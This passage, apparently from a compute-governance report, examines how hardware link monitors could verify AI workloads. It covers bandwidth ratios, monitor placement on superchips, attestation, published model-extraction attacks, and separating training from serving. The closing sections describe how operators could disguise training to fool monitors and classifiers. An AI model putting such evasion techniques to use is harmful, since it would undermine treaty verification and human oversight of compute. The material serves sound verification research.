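The ratio of memory bandwidth to link bandwidth depends on how each maker allocates money and chip edge, so accelerators aren't necessarily becoming more opaque to a monitor on their links. A treaty covering several makers' hardware would need a separate calculation for each accelerator model.

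### One load, 206,000 reads

The ratio compares peak speeds. A particular workload can be far more lopsided, especially when it uses the same data again and again.

Suppose an operator loads a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, onto a single B200. The weights take up 140 GB, which fits in the B200's memory with room left for the attention cache. At 64 GB/s, they take about 2.2 seconds to cross the PCIe link. A real transfer would take a bit longer because packet headers use some of the link's capacity.

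If the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, the B200 has to read the entire 140 GB from HBM to generate each token, which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. In an hour it can read the weights about 206,000 times, moving 28.8 petabytes from HBM to the compute dies. None of those reads crosses a link, so the monitor records the weights moving once, in the 140 GB transfer at the beginning.

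The host link also carries some traffic during that hour. If the accelerator handles 32 conversations at once, each pass through the weights yields 32 tokens, or about 6.6 million tokens an hour. At four bytes each, they amount to 26 megabytes. The CPU also has to send commands to launch each pass. If the CUDA graph were as compact as the longest one that Yan and colleagues measured, each pass would need about 2.2 kilobytes of commands, adding some 460 megabytes over the hour. In total, the host link would carry less than half a gigabyte while the memory delivers 28.8 petabytes, a ratio of about 60 million to one. The ratio of the B200's memory bandwidth to its PCIe bandwidth is only about 63 to one.

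Reading the attention cache also takes memory bandwidth, so a real accelerator would complete fewer passes. But the cache reads stay inside the package too, so the imbalance remains about as large.

In training, by contrast, a monitor on NVLink can record a substantial part of the data movement. Suppose the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier traces is trained by data parallelism. After each step, the accelerators combine 16 GB of gradients. In the common ring method, each accelerator passes pieces to its neighbour until all of them have the total. Each one sends nearly 32 GB and receives the same amount, so almost 64 GB crosses its NVLink connection at every step, about four times the size of the model. The accelerator still reads its weights and activations from HBM many times, and the monitor does not record those reads.

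The gap in speed also limits the DMA reads of HBM that Petrie and Aarne suggest. Copying all 288 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory over PCIe at 64 GB/s would take 4.5 seconds. In that time the GPU could move about 86 TB to and from the same memory, 300 times its capacity. Unless the accelerator pauses, the copy will mix memory contents from different moments. A program could even move data out of the way of the copy as it advances. A verifier who wants a reliable snapshot therefore needs a way to stop the accelerator first, or should read only small regions that aren't supposed to change.

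### What the ratio leaves out

Real workloads often fall well short of peak memory bandwidth. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) found that four H100s running the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 used only 32% of their peak memory bandwidth while generating tokens for 32 requests at once. In separate tests, an H100 reached full bandwidth only when processing more than about 1 GB of data, far more than a typical matrix in a language model. Smaller reads finish so quickly that launching kernels and waiting for memory take up a significant share of the total time. Splitting the model across more accelerators reduces bandwidth use further because each piece is smaller.

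If the B200 in the example did no better than those H100s, it would read through its weights about 66,000 times an hour. That is still a lot of reading that the monitor can't see, but it is a third of the estimate from peak figures, and the PCIe record of the weight load is identical in both cases. The peak figures therefore give only an upper limit on how often the accelerator read its weights from HBM.

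Hardware features can also change the traffic without changing the computation. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add gradients together on their way between accelerators, using SHARP, so each accelerator sends its own values once and receives the total. NVIDIA says this reduces network congestion by up to 50% for such operations. A verifier who expected ring traffic and saw half as much might wrongly conclude that the prover had trained a smaller model. Google's TPU 8i reduces memory traffic while leaving link traffic unchanged. A separate die at the edge of the package combines the values, and ServeTheHome reports that this eliminates the HBM accesses that combining them would otherwise require.

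The compute dies contain small memories and registers that are faster and busier than HBM. A number fetched from HBM may take part in hundreds of operations before the accelerator discards it. Makers seldom publish a total for this traffic, but NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, an unusual inference chip, gives an idea of the speeds. Its 500 MB of on-chip memory runs at 150 TB/s, according to Wccftech, which is nearly eight times Rubin's HBM bandwidth.

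Large on-chip memories can make the ratio misleading. Google gave the TPU 8i 384 MB of on-chip memory to keep a model's active working set there. The more this succeeds, the less often the chip needs HBM, and the measured ratio of HBM traffic to link traffic falls. An external monitor still sees no more than before, because the traffic has moved from HBM to memory on the chip itself. Leaving out HBM altogether, however, can expose more traffic to the monitor. Adiletta and colleagues note that Groq's design needs hundreds of processors to run a 70-billion-weight model, since so little fits on each. Activations then have to travel between the chips constantly, so a monitor on the links would get a good view of the model's progress from one group of layers to the next.

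Byte counts also don't show how useful the traffic is to a verifier. The 206,000 reads in the example are repeats, so they contain no more information about the weights than the single load that crossed the host link, and a hash of that load is enough to identify the file. Those 26 megabytes of tokens are everything the model wrote in an hour. A verifier may therefore be able to learn which model the operator loaded, or what it produced, from a tiny fraction of the traffic. However, the evidence of how much computation took place is in the repeated reads, which the monitor can't see.

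Repeated reads of the weights are redundant only while the weights stay the same. If a kernel changes them in place, each pass may read a slightly different model. The hash still identifies the file that the operator loaded at the start of the hour, but the accelerator may no longer be using those weights.

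## Placing the monitor when CPU and accelerator share a coherent link

In the B200 example, a PCIe link connects the accelerator to its CPU, so the weights and launch commands all pass the monitor. In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, a much faster link connects the two chips instead. AMD's MI300A has no external link between the CPU and the accelerator because they share a package.

### Superchips and shared packages

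A superchip is a module that connects a CPU to one or more GPUs with a coherent link. Each processor can address the other's memory directly, and the hardware ensures that neither uses an outdated copy of the data. NVIDIA calls its version of this link NVLink-C2C, for "chip-to-chip". The figures in the table are totals for both directions of each link.

| Module | Processors | CPU–accelerator link | CPU memory | Accelerator memory |
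|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Hopper | 1 CPU, 1 GPU | 900 GB/s | Up to 512 GB | Up to 96 GB, later 144 GB |
| Grace Blackwell (GB200) | 1 CPU, 2 GPUs | 900 GB/s | About 500 GB | About 370 GiB |
| Vera Rubin | 1 CPU, 2 GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | Up to 1.5 TB | 576 GB |
| AMD MI300A | CPU and GPU dies in one package | Inside the package | Shared | 128 GiB |

NVIDIA says Grace Hopper's link has seven times the bandwidth of a full-width PCIe connection. The table's figure for the GB200's CPU memory is half of the 1 TB that NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists for a tray with two Grace CPUs in the later GB300 version. The figure for the GB200's accelerator memory is the amount that Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) found available to programs in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*.

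The MI300A goes further by putting the CPU and GPU in one package with shared memory. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three CPU dies and six GPU dies on top of four dies that handle communication. The CPU and GPU dies use the same eight stacks of HBM, at up to 5.3 TB/s. The supercomputer El Capitan has 44,544 of these packages.

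### Reading memory without copying it

On a superchip, a program can skip the copies that normally come before and after a kernel. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2024) traces what happens on Grace Hopper when a GPU kernel reads a number still in the CPU's memory.

The GPU first looks in its own caches. If the number isn't there, the GPU has to translate the program's address into a physical one. It checks a small store of recent translations, and if the translation isn't there, it requests it from the CPU, which holds a page table for both processors. If the number is in CPU memory, the GPU requests it over NVLink-C2C. It receives a cache line, a block of 128 bytes, which it keeps in case the kernel needs the neighbouring numbers. The CPU can read HBM in the same way, in blocks of 64 bytes. In the program, these are all ordinary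 loads and stores.

Data can also move in whole pages of 4 or 64 KB. The operating system gives a page a physical location only when a processor first uses it, and puts it in that processor's memory. A hardware counter tracks the GPU's accesses to pages in CPU memory. When the count passes a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU interrupts the CPU, and the driver decides whether to move those pages into HBM.

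The 140 GB model from the earlier example could therefore reach the GPU as 1.1 billion cache lines, in whatever order the kernels read them. Some lines would cross the link repeatedly because the GPU's cache had dropped them. Others would arrive as part of a page. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights of experts that no prompt activated might never leave CPU memory. A monitor would have no transfer with a beginning and an end to hash.

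Most operators will probably still copy the weights into HBM, because reading them from CPU memory is slow. On a GB200, Graddon and colleagues measured 3,963 GB/s for a simple kernel with its data in HBM and 304 GB/s with the data in CPU memory. An operator who left all the weights in CPU memory would generate tokens at roughly a thirteenth of the speed. In a test where the CPU updated 1 GiB of data and the GPU then read it 32 times, copying the data first took 73 milliseconds, against 219 for reading it in place. Based on the times they fitted, copying is already faster if the GPU reads the data twice. A verifier could reasonably require operators to load weights by explicit copy, since most would do it anyway.

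On the MI300A, by contrast, programs have a reason to avoid copies. The CPU and GPU dies read the same HBM, so a copy only wastes time and space. When Wahlgren and colleagues rewrote six scientific programs to work without copies, the new versions could match or beat the speed of the old ones and used up to 44% less memory.

### What disappears from PCIe

A PCIe monitor on a superchip cannot see even explicit copies, because they also travel over the coherent link. Linux still treats the Grace Hopper GPU as a kind of PCIe device, and the GPU has a real PCIe window for reaching its memory. But Agrawal (2024) explains in *vfio/nvgrace-gpu*, a set of NVIDIA driver patches, that the system stops using that window for GPU memory once NVLink-C2C starts up during boot. In later patches, Agrawal extended the driver to Grace Blackwell.

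Launch commands probably cross the coherent link too, judging by how memory works on these machines. On the A40 that Yan and colleagues studied, the queue was in GPU memory and the command buffer was in CPU memory. With the same layout on a superchip, the CPU would write to the queue over NVLink-C2C, and the GPU would fetch the commands over the same link. The doorbell's route is less certain, because the doorbell is a register and Agrawal's description covers only memory. Even if the doorbell write took another route, it would give the monitor only a channel number.

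There is also nowhere convenient to put a device on the coherent link. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) notes that NVIDIA's conventional eight-GPU servers have PCIe switches between the CPU and the GPUs, and a switch is a natural place for a monitor. On the GB200, the CPU and GPUs are so close together on one circuit board that the reference design needs no switch or signal booster between them.

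### The links of a GB200 tray

NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide for the DGX GB200 lists two CPUs and four GPUs in each compute tray, on one or two boards. The first link outside a GPU's package is NVLink-C2C, which leads to the CPU. Another coherent link, at up to 600 GB/s according to Patel and colleagues, connects the two CPUs. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the two superchips as one logical unit running a single operating system. The tray is therefore the smallest sensible unit to enclose, and a casing around only one superchip would leave the link between the CPUs exposed.

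The remaining connections go to network cards, drives and other trays. The table lists them with their normal traffic. The stated purpose of each network comes from NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*.

| Connection | Hardware in each tray | What a monitor there can still record |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster network | Four ConnectX-7 cards, 400 Gb/s each | Gradients and activations passing between racks |
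| External network and storage | Two BlueField-3 cards with 400 Gb/s ports | Training text, prompts, replies, software, weights arriving from storage, saved copies of the model |
| Internal management | The same BlueField-3 cards | Job scheduling, remote logins, usage statistics |
| Hardware management | Three 1 Gb/s ports | Temperatures, power readings, restarts |
| Drives | Four of 3.84 TB for data, one of 1.92 TB for starting up | Whatever the CPU saves or loads |
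| NVLink | Connectors at the back for four GPUs | Traffic with the other GPUs in the rack |

The 140 GB model could also leave through a slow hardware management port, in about 19 minutes at 1 Gb/s. A monitor that covered only the fast network cards would miss that transfer, so the verifier has to monitor, restrict or block every port on the tray.

The inventory also differs between customers. Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to leave out the BlueField-3 cards. They also noted that a tray can work with one external network card, because the coherent link between the CPUs lets each CPU use the other's card. A verifier can start from NVIDIA's reference design but needs the layout of the machines actually installed.

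### Moving the boundary to the network card

The most practical choice is to put the whole tray in a secure enclosure and build the monitor into the tray's network cards. The verifier then treats the CPU as part of the black box. The operator's software can run freely inside the enclosure, but anything it exchanges with the rest of the data centre has to pass through a trusted card.

This avoids the proprietary link, and the cards carry standard InfiniBand or Ethernet. They are also slower, with the four ConnectX-7 cards carrying up to 200 GB/s in each direction, against 900 GB/s for the tray's two NVLink-C2C connections. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon already fits its own network cards to these racks, so NVIDIA's aren't essential. They expect other large cloud companies to find replacing NVIDIA's cards possible but costly, because those companies have their own hardware for managing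 and encrypting their networks. The same arrangement would suit the MI300A, whose package has no external CPU–GPU link.

But the advantage in speed is shrinking. NVIDIA says each Vera Rubin superchip has 0.9 TB/s of network bandwidth. That is 4.5 times as much as the ConnectX-7 cards give a GB200 superchip, and half the bandwidth of Vera Rubin's own coherent link.

In the B200 example, the monitor would lose the launch commands, and only the 26 MB of tokens would pass the network card. The monitor also loses any attention cache or optimiser data that the software moves to CPU memory. Kernel code may never pass the monitor, because the CPU can compile it from source code inside the enclosure. The CPU can also decrypt, decompress or generate data before passing it on, so the bytes entering the tray may look nothing like those that reach the GPU.

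The four local data drives in a tray hold 15 TB in total, enough for more than a hundred 140 GB models. An operator could load one of those models months after it came through the network card, and the monitor would record nothing when it was loaded. The verifier could remove the drives or put a monitor on their PCIe links. Otherwise, it would need to start with empty drives and keep a continuous record from the day the enclosure closed.

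NVLink also leaves the tray, so it needs separate treatment. Patel and colleagues count 5,184 copper NVLink cables in a 72-GPU rack, or 288 for each tray. NVIDIA describes a Grace Hopper feature, Extended GPU Memory, that lets a GPU read the memory of a CPU attached to another GPU. The request goes over NVLink to the other GPU and then over NVLink-C2C to its CPU. With a feature like this, weights could enter a tray without passing through any of its network cards. The verifier must either monitor the NVLink cables or enclose the whole rack.

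The verifier now has to trust the network card and a larger enclosure. The card needs as much scrutiny as any other guarantee processor, because a modern network card runs its own programs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the CPU, which is an advantage if the operator's country designed it.

The card is more central on the GB300. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems*, each ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch connected to the CPU, a GPU and a drive. NVIDIA's slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference list saving NVLink-C2C bandwidth as a benefit, which suggests that network data for the GPU previously went through the CPU. A trusted replacement for this card could monitor the drive as well as the network, but it would be harder to build and audit because it would also have to act as the PCIe switch.

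### Monitoring the coherent link itself

With NVIDIA's help, a monitor could go on NVLink-C2C, where it would recover the launch commands, the weight loads and the data that software keeps in CPU memory. It could also provide more detail than a PCIe monitor gets from a bulk copy. If a kernel reads weights directly from CPU memory, each request includes an address, so the monitor can record which parts of the model the GPU fetched and when.

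This traffic is hard to monitor because of its volume and form. At 450 GB/s in one direction, the link can carry about 3.5 billion 128-byte lines per second. To check a weight file, the monitor would have to put the lines in order by address, discard repeats and follow every change to the page table. Reads served from the GPU's cache never cross the link, so the record would have gaps even for data in CPU memory. A monitor in the path would also delay every load over the link, whereas a short delay to a bulk copy hardly matters.

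Since the link has no connector, the monitoring circuit would probably have to be part of the CPU or GPU. That means waiting for a new generation of chips and trusting NVIDIA to have designed and made the circuit as described. The monitor still couldn't see traffic between the compute dies and HBM, just as it can't on a PCIe machine.

AMD would have to put the monitor inside the MI300A's package, most obviously in the four communication dies, which carry traffic between the CPU and GPU dies and connect both to the HBM. A monitor there could record memory reads that no external device can see, but it would miss reads served from the processors' own caches. It would have to keep up with 5.3 TB/s of memory traffic, and the verifier would have to trust AMD for nearly everything.

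A treaty could avoid some of this by requiring accelerators with PCIe host links, such as the B200 in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. Operators would lose the faster connection to CPU memory, and racks of superchips already in use would need another solution.

### Relying on the CPU's attestation

The CPU issues the launch commands, so another option is to have it keep the record. In attestation, a processor uses a key built into its hardware to sign a statement of the software it has started. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by the company EQTY Lab that uses keys from the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software first loaded. The scheme then uses a temporary key to sign the code and data loaded later for training. An auditor with the detailed logs can compare them with the signatures.

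Monitoring with attested software requires no new device on any link. Unlike a monitor at the network card, the software can log each kernel and its arguments before encryption hides them, and it can identify a weight file before the file is split into cache lines.

The GPU's activity after the launch stays invisible. So does any work done outside the attested software, and Petrie and Aarne stress that an operator can run different software that keeps no record. Attestation can therefore support a claim about what a machine did, but it can't stop the machine from doing something else at another time. Data can also bypass CPU memory. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* describes a direct PCIe link over which a Blackwell GPU and a ConnectX-8 card exchange data this way. Software on the CPU may log the request for such a transfer, but it doesn't handle the contents.

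The verifier now has to trust the CPU, its firmware and the maker's control of the keys. NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU on its superchips, so a state that distrusts the GPU has little reason to accept the CPU's signature. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's confidential computing, which would provide much of the protection for such records, worked with Intel and AMD CPUs but did not yet support NVIDIA's own Grace CPU. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* lists a new generation of confidential computing as a feature of the Rubin platform, so that platform's Vera CPU may be a better candidate.

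Petrie and Aarne also note that NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering, and that researchers sometimes find ways to break CPU protections without touching the hardware. They think attestation may be good enough for domestic regulation. Between states, it would work better inside an enclosure with a trusted network card. If the CPU's log included a weight file that had never come through the card, for example, the operator would have to show where it came from.

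## Inferring the model architecture and the kind of workload

A monitor on the host link or NVLink records transfers, from which the verifier must infer what kind of model and workload produced them. Security researchers have studied the same problem in the context of model theft, where a thief attaches a probe to the computer running a company's neural network and tries to reconstruct the network from the traffic. Two teams showed in 2019 and 2020 how to recover the designs of image-recognition networks this way, although one of their methods depends on a connection that has since moved inside the accelerator package.

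### Kernel timings and memory traces

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack, later known as DeepSniffer, by someone who has one device, such as the computer from a self-driving car. The attacker probes the PCIe bus and the bus between the GPU and its memory chips. They can see addresses, sizes and times but can't read the data, so encrypting the data doesn't prevent the attack. The attack aims to recover the network's architecture, meaning which layers it has, how they connect and how big they are. It doesn't recover the weights.

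PCIe gives the start and finish of each kernel, and so its duration, along with the size of each copy between the CPU and the GPU. The memory bus gives the address and time of every read and write. From these, the thief can calculate how many bytes each kernel read and wrote, and which earlier kernel had produced the data. The reconstruction then has three steps:

1. Identify the layers. Six numbers describe each kernel: its duration, the bytes it read, the bytes it wrote, the ratio of the two, the ratio of its input to its output, and how far back in the sequence its input came from. Different layers can produce similar kernels, and classifying each kernel separately got about 30% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore used a method from speech recognition, which relies on neighbouring words to settle an unclear one. It works because some layers usually follow others.
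2. Connect the layers. If one layer writes to an address and a later layer reads from it, the first feeds the second.
3. Estimate their sizes. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads nearly all of its input from memory, so the bytes it reads give its size. The layers on either side have to match. The sizes of the network's first input and final output come from the copies over PCIe.

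Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks to train and validate the identifier, then tested it on well-known image models running on an NVIDIA K40. They measured error as the number of layers they would have to add, remove or change to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers. The error was 2% for VGG16, 4% for ResNet-34 and 13% for the more complicated NASNet. Size estimates were up to 98% accurate for most types of layer. Several sets of dimensions could still fit the same record, so the result was a group of close candidates, which were accurate enough to be useful in an attack. Images designed to fool the reconstructed models also fooled the original 75.9% of the time, compared with at most 25.5% for images designed to fool models from other families.

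In these tests, Hu and colleagues used nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool that runs on the machine, instead of a physical probe. It supplied the figures they expected a probe to capture. They cite earlier demonstrations of bus probing to show that physical probing is practical.

### What remains when the memory is in the package

The K40's memory chips are separate from the GPU, and a probe can reach the wires that connect them across the circuit board. In a modern accelerator, the memory (HBM) is inside the same package as the processor, so a probe cannot reach the memory traffic.

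This removes most of the data DeepSniffer needs. Of the six numbers that describe each kernel, only the duration is available from PCIe. The second step depends entirely on memory addresses, and the only data left for the third step are the sizes of the whole network's input and output. Reading HBM by DMA wouldn't replace the lost record, because it gives only snapshots of the memory.

A PCIe monitor would see only the number of kernels, how long each one ran, and the sizes of the copies. Hu and colleagues didn't test how well layers can be identified from durations alone. When they classified each kernel separately, their error rate was 30% even with the memory figures included, so it would probably be higher with durations alone.

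DeepSniffer makes no use of the contents of the PCIe traffic, though. If the monitor can read them, it can recover far more.

### The Hermes attack

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a company that sells its model inside a locked machine. The customer can't break into the CPU's software or the GPU, but can put a commercial PCIe analyser between the CPU and the GPU. The researchers tested the attack on three consumer GPUs, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, one at a time. They used three small image models with 8, 60 and 72 layers, the largest of which had about 15 million weights.

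The attacker first prepares by studying models they already know. Zhu and colleagues worked out the format of NVIDIA's undocumented commands by copying recognisable data to the GPU and launching kernels with chosen arguments. They also recorded which kernel code belonged to which type of layer, and where settings such as filter size appear in the launch command.

The theft itself requires the victim model to process a single image:

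1. Put the packets in order. The GPU requests commands and data from the CPU's memory, and the replies can arrive out of sequence. Each reply has a tag that matches it to its request.
2. Discard the irrelevant packets. For the smallest model on the GT 730, about 20,000 of 1,077,756 packets mattered.
3. Identify each layer. A launch command contains the address of its kernel's code. The attacker finds the earlier transfer that put code at that address and looks the code up in the prepared list.
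4. Connect the layers by matching the address where one kernel writes its output with the address where another reads its input.
5. Find the weights by tracing each kernel's arguments back to the transfer that brought those numbers to the GPU.

In the fifth step, the software often copied weights from one part of GPU memory to another before using them. Those copies never crossed PCIe, but the commands for them did. Each command contained the source and destination addresses, so Zhu and colleagues could still track the weights.

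Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the three rebuilt models had exactly the same accuracy as the originals (98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%). The main missing pieces were dropout layers, which developers use only in training. Training settings such as the learning rate were also missing, because running a model doesn't require them.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a verifier, because it shows that a model's architecture and weights can be recovered from one external link. But the recovery works only if the traffic is readable, the recording includes the model being loaded, every layer runs on the GPU, and the software uses familiar kernels.

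### Applying Hermes to language models

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) suggests encrypting PCIe traffic as a defence against Hermes, which NVIDIA's confidential computing now does. A monitor with the keys can still use the method, but one without them cannot carry out any step of the attack that depends on reading a command.

Hermes found between 139 and 1,011 launch commands for each image. A CUDA graph could replace these with one short launch, and the addresses and arguments that Hermes needs would be in the earlier upload of the graph. A monitor that can parse that upload gets the whole launch sequence at once, with less to sort through. But the program needs only one completion signal for the whole graph, so the monitor may be unable to tell how long each kernel ran.

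Language-model software also makes kernels harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues could look up a kernel because image models used the same code from NVIDIA's standard library. But developers of language models often merge several operations into one kernel, or compile kernels for a particular model and accelerator. Hu and colleagues recommended customised compilation as a defence against their attack. A verifier would need a new list of known kernels for each software version, or have to analyse unfamiliar code.

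The larger size of language models is an easier problem. Zhu and colleagues' analyser could hold only 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a model of about 500 MB produced slightly more than that because of the accompanying commands. A permanent monitor could avoid this limit by processing the traffic as it passes.

When a developer spreads a model over many accelerators, each host link carries only one accelerator's commands and weights, so the verifier has to combine the records from all the links. NVLink then carries activations that would otherwise stay inside one accelerator's package, and their sizes are evidence about the architecture. The earlier model, for example, has 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per token. The usual form of tensor parallelism needs two exchanges per layer, so if the model has 32 layers, generating one token for one user involves 64 exchanges of 8 kilobytes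 each. A verifier who saw 64 such exchanges per token and a 16 GB weight load in the records could make a good guess at the model's width, depth and size.

An architecture inferred from transfer sizes would still be a guess, because an 8-kilobyte exchange could be 4,096 two-byte numbers or 8,192 one-byte numbers. The sizes also don't distinguish between models of the same shape that have different weights or different operations within each layer.

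Some direct evidence on language models comes from attacks that use less information than a monitor would have. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a spy program that shares a Grace Hopper superchip with its victim, each confined to its own partition of the GPU. The spy detects the delay when the victim's data moves between CPU and GPU memory over the coherent link. From these delays, it identified general GPU programs and language models with about 90% accuracy or better, and estimated the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6.

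In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of conversations with 28 language models from encrypted internet traffic, using only packet sizes and timing. A PCIe monitor could also use timing, but it would learn less from sizes, because every token number takes up four bytes, while words sent over the internet vary in length. *PAGE404* and *Whisper Leak* both recognise patterns that the researchers had already recorded, whereas Hermes rebuilds an unknown model.

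### Fingerprints from NVLink traffic

The best-documented NVLink experiments also rely on recognition. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program on one GPU and a victim program on another GPU connected to it by NVLink. The spy repeatedly copied a 256-byte packet and timed each copy, which took longer when the victim was using the link. Where the driver allowed it, the spy also read NVIDIA's counters of NVLink traffic, whose totals included other users' data.

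Zhang and colleagues made 50 recordings each of eight molecular simulations and the training of ten neural networks, mostly small image models. They trained a classifier to tell these programs apart and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of each program's runs that it identifies. With two GPUs, the best score was 97.8%. With eight, the best scores from timing alone were 82.3% on one machine and 73.4% on the other. Adding the counters raised these to 90.9% and 85.4%.

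The neural networks were trained with data parallelism, so the amount of traffic depended on the number of weights, which probably made the networks easier to distinguish. An interposed monitor would do better because it records each transfer directly instead of inferring it from delays. However, the experiments used the first two generations of NVLink, on P100 and V100 GPUs without NVLink switches, and Zhang and colleagues left the details of individual layers to future work. A classifier choosing among 18 known programs also has a much easier task than a verifier facing a new one.

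The table sorts the results by the connection they need.

| Attack | Connection | What it recovered | Available to a monitor outside the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | PCIe | Kernel durations, sizes of input and output | Yes, if launches are separate |
| DeepSniffer | Memory bus | Most of the evidence for layer types, connections and sizes | No, with HBM |
| Hermes | PCIe | Architecture, settings and weights | Yes, if the monitor can read the traffic |
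| NVBleed | NVLink | Which of 18 known programs was running | Yes |
| PAGE404 | CPU–GPU coherent link | Which known model was running, approximate token count | Only with a monitor on that link |

### Telling training from serving

Many proposed rules don't require the verifier to know the architecture. A limit on large training runs, for example, mainly requires the verifier to distinguish training from serving (using a finished model to answer requests). Unlike serving, training needs a backward pass and an update to the weights, and both can produce detectable traffic on the links when a developer divides the work among accelerators.

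The next table gives the traffic for the 8-billion-weight model, with 32,768 tokens in each training batch. The figures are the sizes of the blocks being exchanged. The number of bytes that cross a link also depends on how the accelerators combine the blocks.

| Division of work | Training | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16 GB of gradients per step | Nothing between copies of the model |
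| Pipeline parallelism | 268 MB forward and 268 MB back at each boundary | 8 KB forward per token |
| Tensor parallelism | 268 MB, several times per layer, in both passes | 8 KB, twice per layer, for each token |
| Mixture of experts | Activations to the chosen experts and back, in both passes | The same, in the forward pass only |

The timing and direction of transfers often reveal the form of parallelism. Tensor parallelism produces frequent exchanges of equal size among a fixed group of accelerators. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator communicates mainly with the ones before and after it. Expert parallelism produces less regular traffic because the routing depends on the text. Data parallelism produces one large burst per training step, though developers often spread it over the backward pass to save time.

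The clearest sign of training is a regular exchange of data, about the size of the model, between groups of accelerators that otherwise exchange little. In a pipeline, the sign is a large flow of data from later stages back to earlier ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a serving cluster could allow only one-way traffic through its pipeline. They expect this to need custom networking equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

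The evidence is much weaker inside a server. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of using traffic patterns within a server as "medium", with less than a year of development. But they doubt that these patterns distinguish training from serving, because both benefit from dividing a model among nearby accelerators.

The traffic volumes support their doubt. Processing a 32,768-token batch of prompts produces 268 MB exchanges, the same size as in training. In the usual form of tensor parallelism, each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. One training step on a single tensor-parallel group therefore produces about the same traffic as two batches of prompts. The backward pass takes longer than the forward pass, so the gaps between exchanges would differ, but an operator can change them.

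When Scher and Thiergart wrote, a server usually had eight accelerators. NVIDIA's current racks connect 72 accelerators by NVLink, so a much larger training job can now run without traffic between scale-up domains.

Traffic between servers is more useful. Separate copies of a model exchange little data during serving, but in data-parallel training they have to combine their gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on this bandwidth highly feasible within a year, although better methods of distributed training could weaken the distinction between training and serving. They give a low rating to counting the accelerators in each job, because a state could split one training run into many jobs that look unrelated.

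Training and inference are also becoming more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification depends on the two keeping distinct signatures. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many answers, software scores them, and the developer then updates the weights. The accelerators that generate the answers have nearly the same traffic as ones serving customers. The most visible difference may be that the accelerators used for reinforcement learning regularly receive new weights.

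### When the operator shapes the traffic

In all of the attacks above, the victim behaved normally. Hu and colleagues added random noise to the memory figures, and even 30% noise raised the average error only from 8% to 16%. But an operator trying to mislead a verifier would choose the noise deliberately.

An operator can change the record in many ways, such as padding every transfer to the same size, delaying transfers, or rewriting kernels so that they don't appear on any prepared list. Zhu and colleagues considered sending false commands from another program, but noted that an attacker could separate the programs by their command channels. But an operator could instead send the false commands from the same program.

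An operator could also easily hide gradients by declaring them as activations from processing prompts, if the monitor measures only the volume of traffic inside a scale-up domain. For the 32-layer model, the activations exchanged in one forward pass over 32,768 tokens add up to about 17 GB, and a full set of gradients is 16 GB.

A monitor that can read the contents of the traffic has a better chance of identifying the architecture and the kind of workload than one that sees only the traffic pattern, because gradients and activations have different values. But the operator can compress or encrypt the data in its own software before sending it. The traffic pattern alone doesn't prove either the architecture or the kind of workload, because different computations can produce the same pattern.

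Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could easily accept the slowdown from disguises of this kind. They suggest that making training 20% slower might be enough to make it look like inference on some measures.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether disguised training can be detected. Its classifier uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report once a second. These include power draw, temperature and memory use as well as PCIe traffic in each direction, so the results don't show how well a link monitor alone would work. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across the collected workloads, but an early version trained only on undisguised workloads missed many disguised ones. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version detected.

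| Disguise | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Classifier also trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically steering the GPU's utilisation | 0% | 80% |
| Varying utilisation | 6% | 94% |
| Keeping utilisation low | 11% | 59% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Mixing the two on several GPUs and spreading out the NVLink traffic | 72% | 100% |

The second column of results suggests that a verifier can learn from earlier attempts. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was especially hard to hide, and they attribute this partly to NVLink traffic. But NVLink traffic isn't one of their nine readings, so it could have affected the classifier only indirectly.

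The evader also had a copy of the classifier, as a state that helped to design the monitor might well have. In one strategy, the evader trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when it rose. Such strategies escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After training on other strategies of this type, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the ones it hadn't seen.

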